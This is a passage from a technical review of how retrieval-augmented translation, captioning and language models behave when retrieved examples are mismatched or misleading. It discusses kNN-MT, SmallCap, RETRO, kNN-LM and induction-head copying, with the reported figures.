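Meta-k also has no information about the translation model's probabilities. *Towards Robust k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examined Meta-k on software text with a matched datastore. When the right word was missing from the neighbours, Meta-k gave retrieval about the same weight whether the translation model had assigned that word a high or a low probability.

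Their own system adds these probabilities to the inputs and uses them both to set $\lambda$ and to reduce the weight of neighbours whose words the translation model assigns low probability. During training, they also added random noise to some keys and sometimes inserted the right word when retrieval had missed it. With matched datastores, the system averaged 47.74 BLEU, compared with 46.90 for Meta-k.

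One test by Jiang, Lu and colleagues resembles using a datastore from another domain, though they didn't try that directly. They deleted the entries whose words the translation model had predicted with the most confidence, so the datastore lacked the words the model could supply by itself. With 60 percent of the software datastore deleted this way, Meta-k fell from 47.88 to 41.05, while their system fell only from 48.90 to 45.52. When they deleted 60 percent at random, the two systems scored within half a point of each other. The translation model's confidence was thus most useful where the model was right and the datastore lacked the right word, as when a software sentence is translated with a datastore of leaflets.

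Jiang, Wang and colleagues used a network with different inputs, setting $\lambda$ from the current hidden state and a weighted average of the retrieved keys. The network also learns the temperature. They trained it on the sentences that made up the datastore, so retrieval would have returned each training sentence as a perfect match for itself. To prevent this, they discarded the nearest neighbour during training. Without this step, scores fell sharply on both news and specialist text. Hoang and colleagues sampled from the top ten matches for much the same reason.

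This system came within 1.6 points of the baseline on news into German and 1.3 points into English. Like Meta-k, it trained only on specialist text, so a learned weight can generalize to a mismatch absent from its training data. The hidden state may help because it contains information about the kind of text being translated, which distances and word counts lack. But the two papers used different models and test sets, so their results don't show which inputs work better.

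### Why a mixed datastore did little harm

Khandelwal and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that kNN-MT is robust to out-of-domain examples. When they put news and all five specialist domains into one datastore, scores stayed close to those with matched datastores. Medical text scored 54.54, compared with 54.35 with the medical datastore alone, although medical entries made up only about 0.6 percent of the mixture. Software text improved from 45.82 to 48.63.

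This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' results, because the mixed datastore included the right domain. The search returns only the closest keys, so millions of unsuitable entries make no difference as long as suitable ones are closer. The datastore in the swapped test had no suitable entries, but the search still had to return 32 neighbours.

In the same paper, a datastore of news alone did no harm in any of the five specialist domains, which is harder to reconcile with the swapped test. It raised the score on software text from 37.98 to 40.27 and on the Koran from 16.30 to 17.99. This datastore had 770 million entries, compared with 5.7 million for medicine, and probably covered far more subjects. The translation model had also trained on the same sentences, so the neighbours may often have contained the words it would have produced without them.

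Tuning may also be part of the reason. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on validation sets, but they list the chosen values only for matched datastores. Someone who tunes on the domain of the text can lower $\lambda$ to zero if the datastore is useless, so their system should rarely fall much below the baseline. Zheng and colleagues tuned on the domain of the datastore, which favours a high $\lambda$, and kept that value when the text came from another domain.

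Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested one fixed $\lambda$ for all domains, with a datastore that combined the general training data and the five specialist collections. News translation got worse even though the general data was included, with scores falling from 27.20 to 24.72 into German and from 31.49 to 25.87 into English. A $\lambda$ high enough for law or medicine was apparently too high for news, which the model already translated well. With a learned $\lambda$, the scores rose to 27.69 and 31.94. In a separate comparison, learning only $\lambda$ raised both scores above the baseline, while learning only the temperature did not.

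They also used the mixed datastore to translate two kinds of text it didn't contain, the Bible and subtitles from educational videos. Average BLEU fell from 18.86 to 17.96 with a fixed $\lambda$ but rose to 19.74 with a learned one. A varied datastore thus seems to offer some protection even when it lacks the right domain, perhaps because the search can choose from several partly suitable domains.

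### Turning retrieval off at a distance

A simpler remedy is to let $\lambda$ depend on the distance to the nearest neighbour, $d_0$, which restores some of the information that the formula for $p_{\text{kNN}}$ discards. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, use the rule

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_0}{\tau}\right)$$

with $\tau=100$. A nearest neighbour at distance 30 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.7. At distance 100 or more, $\lambda$ is zero and the translation model works alone. The system first uses BM25 to find up to 16 similar sentence pairs and builds a small datastore from those, which avoids storing the whole collection as hidden states. With matched collections, average BLEU over four domains was 46.4 with the distance rule and 42.3 without it.

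If leaflet entries lie far from every software sentence, this rule should prevent the harm completely, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it on mismatched domains. The best cut-off also seems to differ between domains. On the Koran, their system scored 20.5 without the rule and 19.5 with it. In *Simply Trainable Nearest Neighbour Machine Translation with GPU Inference*, Amer, Abouelenin and colleagues (2024) varied $\tau$ on the same domain and got their best score at 300, three times the recommended value. They replaced the rule with a one-layer network that learns the relation between distance and $\lambda$ from each domain's validation sentences. A company would train this network on leaflets, and the distances that are acceptable for leaflets may be too large for manuals.

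### Keys from a model of another domain

All these remedies depend on the hidden states placing suitable entries closer than unsuitable ones. But the translation model computes those states, and it may have been trained on another domain. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Bridging the Domain Gaps in Context Representations*, using datastores that matched the text. For a software sentence that called for "spreadsheet", keys from a news model led to neighbours with the value "table". After they fine-tuned the model on software text and rebuilt the datastore with it, the neighbours included "spreadsheet". In all four domains they tested, the neighbours' top word was correct more often when the keys came from a fine-tuned model.

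Maintaining a separate fine-tuned model for every domain takes a lot of resources, so Cao and colleagues trained a network that corrects the stored keys once, before the system goes into use. For a news model with a medical datastore, the share of correct top words rose from 72.56 to 74.18 percent and BLEU rose from 54.12 to 55.77. Across 16 pairs of domains, the improvement tended to be larger when the model's domain differed more from the text's (correlation 0.66).

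They also tried translation models fine-tuned on the wrong specialist field. With a software datastore, a medical model scored 29.06 on software text, far below the news model's 45.99 with the same datastore. A matched datastore therefore isn't enough for good results. Some of the gap must come from the medical model's own weakness at translating software text, and without a no-retrieval baseline we can't tell whether retrieval made things worse. The result also suggests that when the datastore is mismatched, distance may not reliably indicate which entries are irrelevant. A model that knows little about software may compute similar hidden states for restarting a tablet and swallowing one, so the leaflet entries would look close.

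### Work since 2025

Much of the continuing research on kNN-MT tries to reduce the storage and time it needs. Dai and colleagues report that the law datastore takes up 37 gigabytes, although the sentences themselves fit into less than a tenth of a gigabyte. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae, 2025) made translation with a large datastore more than four times faster by training the translation model to spread its hidden states more evenly. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) uses kNN-MT in work on sharing knowledge between languages. For language models, *Memory Decoder* (2025) replaces the datastore with a small model trained to imitate $p_{\text{kNN}}$, but it still averages two sets of probabilities, so the weight must still be chosen.

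Tokarchuk and colleagues used only matched datastores, but they reported both BLEU and COMET, a score trained to predict human ratings. Standard kNN-MT raised BLEU on medical text from 40.4 to 55.0, while COMET rose only from 83.05 to 84.41. On the Koran, BLEU rose by almost four points and COMET fell from 72.48 to 72.38. Amer and colleagues saw the same difference and suggested that COMET is less sensitive to specialist terms because it was trained on general text. Another possibility is that retrieval often replaces an acceptable wording with the one in the reference, which raises BLEU more than it would raise a human reader's rating. BLEU could also overstate the harm from mismatched datastores, because it counts an unusual but correct wording as an error, just as it counts the word "pill" in a software manual. Zheng and colleagues and Jiang, Wang and colleagues measured that harm only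 in BLEU.

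## Image captioning with captions borrowed from other pictures

Some image-captioning models, which write a sentence describing a picture, first retrieve captions that people wrote for similar pictures and use them as a guide. These captions may mention things that aren't in the new picture. In tests of SmallCap, a small captioning model, unsuitable captions lowered the scores far below those of a model without retrieval, even though SmallCap also receives the picture and should be able to ignore captions that don't match it.

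### How SmallCap works

*SmallCap* (Ramos, Martins and colleagues, 2022) builds a captioning model from two existing networks, CLIP and the small language model GPT-2. CLIP turns pictures and texts into embeddings in a shared space, where a picture lies close to texts that describe it. Ramos and colleagues left the weights of both networks unchanged and trained only the attention layers that connect them, which hold 7 million of the model's 218 million weights.

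To caption a picture, the system uses CLIP to find the four captions in the datastore whose embeddings are most similar to the picture's. It puts them in a prompt that reads "Similar images show", followed by the four captions and then "This image shows". GPT-2 completes the last sentence, with access to the picture through the added attention layers. Because the search compares the picture directly with text, the datastore doesn't need to contain any pictures.

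SmallCap was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, and the training captions also served as the datastore. On new COCO pictures, retrieval raised the CIDEr score (which can exceed 100) from 112.6 to 120.8 in a version that used the language model OPT-350M instead of GPT-2. The retrieved captions provide much of the information by themselves, since a version trained on them with blank pictures scored 90.1. Returning the most similar caption scored only 65.5, so SmallCap does more than copy that caption.

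In one of the paper's examples, SmallCap described camels as a horse when the datastore didn't suit the picture. The picture, from the Flickr30k collection, shows two girls riding camels. Of the four captions retrieved from COCO, one mentioned a horse and two mentioned only an "animal", and SmallCap generated "a couple of people riding on top of a horse". When the datastore held Flickr30k captions, all four retrieved captions mentioned camels, and so did the output.

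### Order matters little, content a great deal

*Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how the order of retrieved captions affects SmallCap. The OPT version scored 120.3 on COCO with the most similar caption first, 120.1 with the captions shuffled and 119.7 with the order reversed. Order mattered much more for XGLM, the translation model that did worse when a bad example came last. However, all the captions given to SmallCap in this test were relevant, so reordering them could not put a misleading one in an influential position.

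Changing the content had a much larger effect. The table gives COCO scores with relevant captions and with random ones. It also includes scores for a version trained on sampled captions, a remedy discussed below.

| Captions in prompt | Top captions | Top, after sampled training | Random captions | Random, after sampled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.1 | 116.0 | 73.2 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 116.8 | 117.4 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
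| 3 | 118.3 | 118.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 120.1 | 119.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |

Ramos and colleagues' model without retrieval scored 112.6. The full model scored 7.5 points higher than that with four good captions and 42.5 points lower with four random ones. The baseline was trained separately, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. With random captions, the full model even scored below the 90.1 of a version that had good captions but no picture, though that version was trained for those conditions.

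Slightly worse captions lowered the score only a little. It was still 117.1 when Li and colleagues used the captions ranked fourth to seventh in similarity. Random captions are also a harsher test than a datastore from another domain, because the retriever still returns the closest captions in that datastore. For example, the COCO captions for the camel picture at least described people riding an animal.

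### Words that most of the captions share

Li and colleagues suspected that SmallCap favours words that several captions have in common. They call a word $T$ a majority token if it appears in more than half of the $K$ retrieved captions $R_1,\dots,R_K$:

$$C_T=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[T\in R_j]>\frac{K}{2}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[T\in R_j]$ is 1 if caption $j$ contains the word $T$ and 0 otherwise. The count leaves out common words such as "a", "on" and "with". With four captions, a word has to appear in at least three. In one of the paper's examples, three of the four captions contained "elephant", and SmallCap's caption included an elephant that wasn't in the picture.

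To test the idea, they gave SmallCap three captions at a time and measured how often the majority tokens, those shared by at least two of the captions, appeared in its output. The rate was 86.47 percent with two good captions and one from an unrelated picture, and 20.84 percent with one good caption and two from an unrelated picture. SmallCap usually left out the words that the two unrelated captions shared, so it doesn't simply follow the majority.

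Both figures can include words that the model didn't copy. The words that two good captions share usually describe the picture, so a model might write many of them without retrieval. Words from an unrelated picture's caption can also be right by chance, because the count includes words such as "man" and "two", which suit many photographs. Li and colleagues don't report how often a model without retrieval would write the same words, so 20.84 percent probably overstates how often the bad captions misled the model.

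Majority tokens also don't fully explain the fall from 120.1 to 70.1. Li and colleagues found that randomly chosen captions share few words, so the model had few majority tokens to copy. They argue that this shortage is the problem, because a model that depends on shared words then has nothing useful to draw on. SmallCap may also take words from single captions, as it may have done with "horse". A single random caption did nearly as much harm as four, which fits this second explanation.

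### What the attribution and attention evidence adds

A more direct way to detect copying is to trace an output word back to the input words that made it more likely. Li and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral input $x'$, moves gradually to the actual input $x$, and adds up the effect of each input value $x_i$ on the score $F$ of the output word:

$$\text{attribution}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

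A positive attribution means the input raised the score, and a negative attribution means the input lowered it. When SmallCap generated "umbrella" or "cattle", the same words in the retrieved captions had high attributions. When it generated "boy", the word "her" in a caption had a negative attribution. Across the tests with two bad captions and one good one, majority tokens had larger attributions than other tokens, especially when the output word also appeared in the captions.

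This is better evidence of copying than word overlap, because it concerns what influenced the output. But the comparison was with all other words in the captions, apparently including ones such as "a" and "on", which would have little influence on the choice of a noun anyway. A comparison with nouns that appear in only one caption would better isolate the effect of appearing in most of the captions. High attribution also doesn't show that the output would have been right without the word.

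The attention weights are harder to interpret. In the first layers of the language model, many attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) gave the most weight to the retrieved captions or to the words already written. In later layers, the most weight went to the marker at the start of the text, a known pattern in GPT-2. The attention layers for the picture mostly gave more weight to CLIP's summary of the whole picture than to its individual regions, except near the end. Li and colleagues interpret this weak attention to regions as a sign that the text can mislead the model. But the summary also contains information about the picture, so attention to it isn't attention to the captions.

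### Why copying paid during training

SmallCap's training data encouraged it to rely on words shared by the retrieved captions, because those words were usually correct. Li and colleagues counted how often the majority tokens also appeared in the correct captions. In training, they did so in 88.0 percent of cases with two retrieved captions, 97.5 percent with three and 99.2 percent with four. Shared words were less reliable on the validation pictures, which the model hadn't trained on, where the figures were 74.7, 86.5 and 91.0 percent.

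With four retrieved captions, majority tokens appeared in 96.7 percent of the model's captions for validation pictures, but in only 91.0 percent of the correct captions. This difference of nearly six points suggests some over-reliance even when retrieval works well, although it is small compared with the harm from random captions.

These counts show that copying worked, but not that this is why the model copies. In a preliminary experiment that bears on the cause, Li and colleagues trained a version on the two best captions, one lower-ranked caption and one irrelevant caption, expecting it to learn to ignore the irrelevant one. Instead, its score with random captions fell from 70.1 to 66.7, and its score on unfamiliar objects fell from 68.3 to 39.4. They attribute the drops to the amount of noise. Another possible reason is that three of the four captions still fitted the picture, so the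 words they shared remained a reliable guide. Such training could even strengthen the model's tendency to copy words that most of the captions share.

### Sampled captions and a broader datastore

Li and colleagues had more success when they trained with captions sampled at random from the seven most similar, as Hoang and colleagues had done with retrieved examples for their translation system. With one random caption in the prompt, the score rose from 73.2 to 98.9. With four, it rose by only three points. Every version still scored below the no-retrieval baseline when given random captions.

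Sampling four captions from the top seven has a small effect because it changes the training examples little. Any such sample includes at least one of the top four captions, and more than two on average. A single caption drawn from the top seven is the top caption only one time in seven. In a comparison of the two ranges, sampling four from the top 50 instead of the top seven raised the score with random captions from 71.0 to 81.2 but slightly lowered scores with good captions.

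Sampling also barely changed how much of the output came from the captions. With four good captions, the share of output words that were majority tokens fell from 54.5 to 53.3 percent. Hoang and colleagues had found a similarly small drop in translation.

Li and colleagues tested the remedy across domains on two collections, with COCO captions as the datastore. VizWiz contains photographs that blind people took, often of household products. NoCaps includes objects missing from COCO, and its "out-of-domain" pictures show only such objects. With four captions, sampling raised the VizWiz score from 35.5 to 35.7, and always keeping the most similar caption while sampling the other three raised it to 36.0. The table gives the NoCaps out-of-domain results, including those with a datastore that also contains web captions.

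| Captions in prompt | COCO datastore | COCO, sampled training | With web captions | With web captions, sampled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.3 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 68.3 | 71.1 | 91.2 | 93.1 |

With four retrieved captions, sampling raised the score by 2.8 points, while adding web captions to the datastore raised it by 22.9 without retraining. Once the datastore contained web captions, sampling lowered the score with one or two retrieved captions and raised it with three or four. A model trained to rely less on its top match may lose useful information when the datastore already has a suitable caption.

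The size of the improvement from sampling is uncertain. With ordinary training and the COCO datastore, the scores are the same for one and two captions, and for three and four, in all three parts of NoCaps, which looks like an error in the paper's table. In another of the paper's tables, a published SmallCap model with an OPT decoder scores 76.3 on the out-of-domain pictures, higher than the 71.1 after sampling. Differences in training may explain this gap, but they would then affect the score more than sampling does.

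The large effect of the datastore is much better supported, because Ramos and colleagues found it too. Their GPT-2 model scored 34.5 on VizWiz with COCO captions, 42.4 with web captions and 47.7 with VizWiz's own. On Flickr30k, web captions did better than Flickr30k's own (58.4 against 55.4), so a large general datastore can be more useful than a smaller one from the right domain. The drawback is that the web datastore takes up 49 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 for the COCO one.

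A broader caption datastore removes the mismatch but doesn't make the model better at handling it, as with Khandelwal and colleagues' mixed datastore in translation. Neither SmallCap paper reports a no-retrieval score on VizWiz or NoCaps, so the lower scores with COCO captions could mean that those captions didn't help, rather than that they hurt.

### Newer captioning models

*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (Fonseca, Martins and Rocha, 2025) describes a successor to SmallCap that trains on captions alone, using text embeddings in place of pictures. Its datastore has about 16 million captions from COCO and the web. The model scored 76.6 on COCO without retrieved captions, 101.6 with only the retrieved captions and 103.4 with both. Adding the picture embedding to the retrieved captions raised the score by less than two points,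 though the embedding also helped choose those captions. Such a model would have little other information to use if the captions were wrong, but Fonseca and colleagues didn't test this. As with SmallCap, the order of the captions made almost no difference.

*RORPCap* (2025) instead passes on only the words for objects and relations from the retrieved captions, to remove adjectives, adverbs and position words that could interfere with the new caption. This could reduce copied detail, but the elephant and the horse were both objects, so preventing those errors would require checking the objects against the picture.

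Larger vision-language models can read several pictures and texts in one prompt, so they can take each borrowed caption together with its picture. In principle, they can then detect how the old picture differs from the new one. But *Exploring Diverse In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2023) reports that even when the example pictures were identical to the test picture, the model mostly produced text that resembled the example captions and had little to do with the picture. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning*, measured this copying with the CIDEr score between the output and the example captions. In OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, choosing examples with similar pictures raised the ordinary CIDEr score, partly through copying, and made both models more vulnerable to poor captions.

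The example pictures seem to matter little. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) gave seven models retrieved COCO examples, then replaced the example pictures with black ones. Most models scored about the same. Further training to follow instructions made one model, Idefics2, better without examples but about 20 CIDEr points worse with them, apparently because it used the example captions less. Such a model might be misled less by mismatched captions, but it would also gain less from good ones.

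*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested mismatched examples, but the task was answering questions about pictures, not captioning them. Similar examples worked better than random ones when they came from the same collection as the question, but worse when they came from another collection. This was partly because the test required an exact match, and answers from the other collection could suggest the wrong format. But the models also copied answers from the examples. In further tests, the results of newer models, including one with 72 billion parameters, changed little with the number or choice of examples.

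### Pictures against false captions

*The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) found cases, including some with medical images, where a model answered correctly from the picture alone but wrongly when also given an accurate document. Adding the document reduced the model's attention to the picture and spread it more thinly. But attention looked the same when the model answered correctly with the document, so this change can't by itself explain the errors. Answers were also better when the key evidence was near the end of the document. SmallCap's insensitivity to the order of four short captions may therefore not extend to long texts.

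In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) test more directly whether a model relies on text or on the image. They asked questions such as "What animal is shown in the image?" and supplied either a correct caption or the same caption with a wrong answer substituted. They also asked each question without a caption, which gives the no-retrieval baseline missing from the cross-domain tests of SmallCap.

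The four open models answered 92.5 to 94.2 percent of the questions correctly with a true caption and about 68 to 75 percent with the picture alone. With a false caption, the best of them, InternVL3, fell to 54 percent, and the smallest, a LLaVA model with half a billion parameters, fell to 24 percent. False captions lowered accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points compared with the picture alone. These models are small or older, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, showed the same weakness. On 500 of the questions, its accuracy fell from 96.8 percent with true captions to 60.2 percent with false ones.

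Following a false caption isn't always a mistake in weighing the evidence, since a blurred picture may be less reliable than a clear sentence. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compared each model's answer with what it would give from either source alone:

$$L(I,T)-L_0=w_I\,[L(I)-L_0]+w_T\,[L(T)-L_0]$$

$L$ is the log odds the model gives the false answer over the true one. The model sees the picture and caption in $L(I,T)$, only the picture in $L(I)$, only the caption in $L(T)$ and neither in $L_0$. If the two sources are independent and the model combines them correctly, both weights are 1. LLaVA-1.6 had a weight of 0.63 for the picture and 0.78 for the caption, so it relied too heavily on the caption relative to the picture. InternVL3 had weights of 0.90 for the picture and 0.61 for the caption, yet false captions still lowered its accuracy. This can happen even when the caption's weight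 is below 1, if the model already treats the caption as very strong evidence. The weights don't measure whether that trust is justified.

They also separated copying from a preference for certain words, which Li and colleagues' test of SmallCap could not do. They paired pictures of different things, such as a dog and a cat, and gave each picture a caption naming the other animal. A model that follows the captions answers "cat" and then "dog", while one that prefers the word "dog" gives that answer both times. Depending on the model, 28 to 41 percent of the pairs produced the same answer twice. Some apparent copying is therefore a tendency to name familiar things, which could also explain why SmallCap described a camel as a horse. Ramos and colleagues note that it tends towards objects common in its training data.

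Comparing the answers with and without captions could also serve as a safeguard. If the answers differ, the system can use the one from the picture alone. This restored the models to their picture-only accuracy when the caption was false, but it lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 percentage points when the caption was true and the picture was heavily blurred.

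## A language model whose gains came mostly from copied words

The translation and captioning systems retrieved finished outputs that they could reuse. RETRO, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, retrieves ordinary text, which could supply facts and ideas as well as wording. Later tests showed that most of its gain came from words that also appeared in the retrieved text.

### How RETRO works

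Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built RETRO, a model that splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a retriever finds the stored chunks whose embeddings are closest to its own, called its neighbours. RETRO receives each neighbour and the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. If a stored passage resembles the text so far, its continuation may resemble what comes next.

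RETRO reads the neighbours through a small encoder and added attention layers while it predicts the following chunk. The retriever stays fixed, but the encoder and attention layers learn during training how to use the text it returns. RETRO could therefore learn to combine retrieved text with the knowledge stored in its parameters, or to ignore it, which kNN-MT with a fixed weight can't do.

The largest version, with 7.5 billion parameters and a datastore of almost two trillion tokens, performed about as well as GPT-3 on a broad collection of texts, with 25 times fewer parameters. Part of its success came from test passages that were also in the datastore. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a value of 10 corresponds to choosing evenly among ten tokens. On Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 22.96 without retrieval to 18.97 with a datastore of Wikipedia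 text and to 3.92 with the full datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the 3.92 partly to copies of test text that they failed to remove.

To check whether RETRO did more than copy, its developers compared each test chunk with the ten closest chunks in the training data and measured the longest run of shared tokens. They then recalculated the loss using only chunks whose longest run was at most an eighth of the chunk's length (eight tokens for a full chunk). RETRO still did better than a model without retrieval. They took this as a sign of a "non trivial" ability to generalize from its weights and the retrieved text together.

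### Sorting tokens by overlap

A chunk can pass that filter and still share many short phrases with its neighbours, and an average over the chunk doesn't show which tokens produced the gain. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) therefore rebuilt RETRO and examined its predictions token by token in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. Retrieval lowered their model's loss by 11 percent overall, but by 42 percent on computer code and only 3 percent on Wikipedia.

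They gave each token an overlap $n$, the length of the longest phrase ending in that token that also appears in one of its neighbours. Suppose the model has to predict "Restart the tablet after the update", and a neighbour contains "Swallow the tablet after the meal". If every word is one token, the overlaps are:

| Token to predict | Longest shared phrase ending in it | Overlap $n$ |
|---|---|---|
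| Restart | none | 0 |
| the | the | 1 |
| tablet | the tablet | 2 |
| after | the tablet after | 3 |
| the | the tablet after the | 4 |
| update | none | 0 |

At an overlap of five, the average loss was 6 percent of the loss for tokens with no overlap. For example, a loss of 5 means the model gave the right token a probability of 0.7 percent, while a loss of 0.3, which is 6 percent as large, means a probability of 74 percent.

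Tokens in long shared phrases may be easy to predict even without retrieval, because stock phrases recur everywhere. Norlund and colleagues therefore also calculated how much retrieval changed the loss of each token $x_i$:

$$\Delta L_i = L_i^{\text{off}} - L_i^{\text{on}}$$

A positive value means retrieval helped. The sum was positive whenever at least one token overlapped, and with three or more, retrieval almost never made a prediction worse. With no overlap, retrieval improved some predictions and worsened others, and did slight harm overall. The paper concludes that the gains came "almost exclusively" from copying.

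The neighbour matches the text for four words in a row but then continues with "meal" instead of "update", so a model that follows it gives the correct word a lower probability than it would have without the neighbour.

However, some harm at zero overlap is hard to avoid. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that gives more probability to the words in its neighbours must give less to others, and this analysis groups tokens by whether the neighbours contained the right word. The small net harm is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, but better evidence against the kind of generalization that Borgeaud and colleagues had in mind. If RETRO drew much on the meaning of its neighbours, a passage about pills should have helped it predict "medication" even where that word was missing, and such gains should have outweighed the losses.

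Shared wording doesn't prove copying either, since a model could use a neighbour's meaning to predict a word that happens to appear in it. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found support for the copying account in a follow-up, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. Across chunks, the gain from retrieval correlated more strongly with the number of shared tokens (0.49) than with the closeness of the embeddings (0.33). They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, which matches words, without retraining the model. Perplexity fell to 8.95, compared with 10.87 with the embedding search and 14.00 without retrieval.

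### What to expect in another domain

If the gain depends on shared wording, it should shrink when the datastore comes from a domain that shares little wording with the input. This is an inference, because Norlund and colleagues never paired a text with a datastore from another domain. Their large gain on code is consistent with this inference, since code shares more tokens with its neighbours than other kinds of text do, and their data contained many exact duplicates. But code differs from Wikipedia in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap.

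Their model was also small, with 425 million parameters and a datastore of 52 billion tokens, about 2.5 percent the size of the original's. The baseline was the same model, trained with retrieval and then tested with the added attention layers removed. If this made it weaker than a model trained without retrieval, the comparison overstates the gains and understates the harm at zero overlap. The bias is probably small, since Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO with retrieval switched off did nearly as well as an ordinary model.

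RETRO seems to tolerate unhelpful neighbours fairly well in the original results. On mathematics problems and Ubuntu chat logs, the largest RETRO did no better than the model without retrieval, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the neighbours were of no use there. On Wikitext-103, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval and fell to 18.97 with a datastore of four billion tokens of Wikipedia. With 18 billion tokens sampled from all their sources, it was 20.33, which was worse than with Wikipedia alone but still better than without retrieval. kNN-MT with a fixed weight often did much worse with an unsuitable datastore than with none. RETRO's training included useless neighbours throughout, so it had the chance to learn when to disregard them.

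*Retro-li* (Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing new domains. The researchers trained a small RETRO-style model on Wikipedia, then tested it on seven other kinds of text, including news, contracts and web pages. For each one, they gave the model a datastore from the new domain but did not train it further. The datastores were small and shared almost no tokens with the test text.

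The control was the same model given a copy of its own input in place of useful neighbours. Compared with this control, real neighbours lowered perplexity by 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the seven new domains. These gains were small, as the copying account predicts when there is little to copy. But they were consistent, so neighbours seem to help somewhat even without much shared wording. In this test the model came from another domain and the datastore fitted, which is the reverse of the software company's problem.

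An earlier experiment in the same paper did find harm from poor neighbours, but unstable training may explain much of the difference. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 32.06 without retrieval, and between 45 and 51 in four of the five settings where a less suitable embedding model chose the neighbours. However, two of the five settings with the better embedding model were also worse than no retrieval, and some training runs had got stuck.

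### How a transformer copies

Overlap counts don't show how a model copies. The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which completes the pattern $[A][B]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads in 34 language models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

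The operation needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the input contains "Swallow the tablet after the meal", followed by "Restart the tablet after".

1. The first head adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The "the" in front of "meal" now carries the information that "after" preceded it.
2. When the model has to continue from the second "after", the second head searches for earlier tokens whose record says "after". It finds that "the" and raises its probability.

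The next step works the same way. An induction head can also match several recent tokens, so when the latest tokens are "after the", it would raise the probability of "meal".

Induction heads apply the same rule whatever $A$ and $B$ are, so they work even on sequences of random tokens. Researchers identify them by testing whether a head matches and copies on such sequences. Olsson and colleagues point out that the rule can work on unfamiliar material, as long as patterns early in the text also hold later. A retrieved example from another domain breaks that condition, because the phrase before the gap matches but the word that followed it in the leaflet is wrong for the manual.

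Some heads that copy literally also seem to match approximately, completing $[A^*][B^*]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$, where $A^*$ and $B^*$ only resemble $A$ and $B$. Such a head might use "restart the tablet after the update" to continue "reboot the device after the". This makes copying harder to distinguish from generalization, since the head would apply a pattern to new words.

When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models their evidence is mainly correlational, so it is less certain that induction heads account for most in-context learning there.

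The mechanism applies most directly when the system adds retrieved text to the input, as with translation examples in a prompt. RETRO's neighbours go through a separate encoder, so they aren't in the sequence that an ordinary induction head searches for matches. RETRO's added attention layers may have learned to match and repeat text in a similar way, but Norlund and colleagues didn't examine the attention heads.

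### Nearest-neighbour language models

A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, uses the word-by-word lookup and weighted average that Khandelwal and colleagues later adapted for translation. Retrieval can raise the probability only of words that followed a retrieved context, so in that sense a kNN-LM always copies. It is still unclear how closely the wording of the current context must match that of the retrieved one for the copied word to be useful.

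Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, tested this by removing every passage from the datastore that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text. The results differed greatly between Wikipedia and a collection of old books:

| Test text | No retrieval | Full datastore | Long overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Wikitext-103) | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
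| Books (PG-19) | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

The figures are perplexities. Removing the long overlaps eliminated about three quarters of the gain on Wikipedia and about 15 percent of it on books.

In one of their examples from the books, the phrase "laying his hand affectionately" still had an exact match in another novel in the datastore. A limit of eight words allows such matches, as did Borgeaud and colleagues' limit of eight tokens, so much of the gain on books may still come from short shared phrases. But some useful neighbours shared less. A line about floating down a "historic stream" matched one about boats going up a "majestic stream", where the scene is similar but only the last word is the same.

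Drozdov and colleagues also let the weight of retrieval depend on how similar the closest neighbour was. Compared with a fixed weight, this lowered Wikipedia perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50, but only from 18.05 to 18.03 once they had removed the long overlaps. The adjustment helped mainly when the datastore contained some very good matches, though even the fixed weight did no harm without them.

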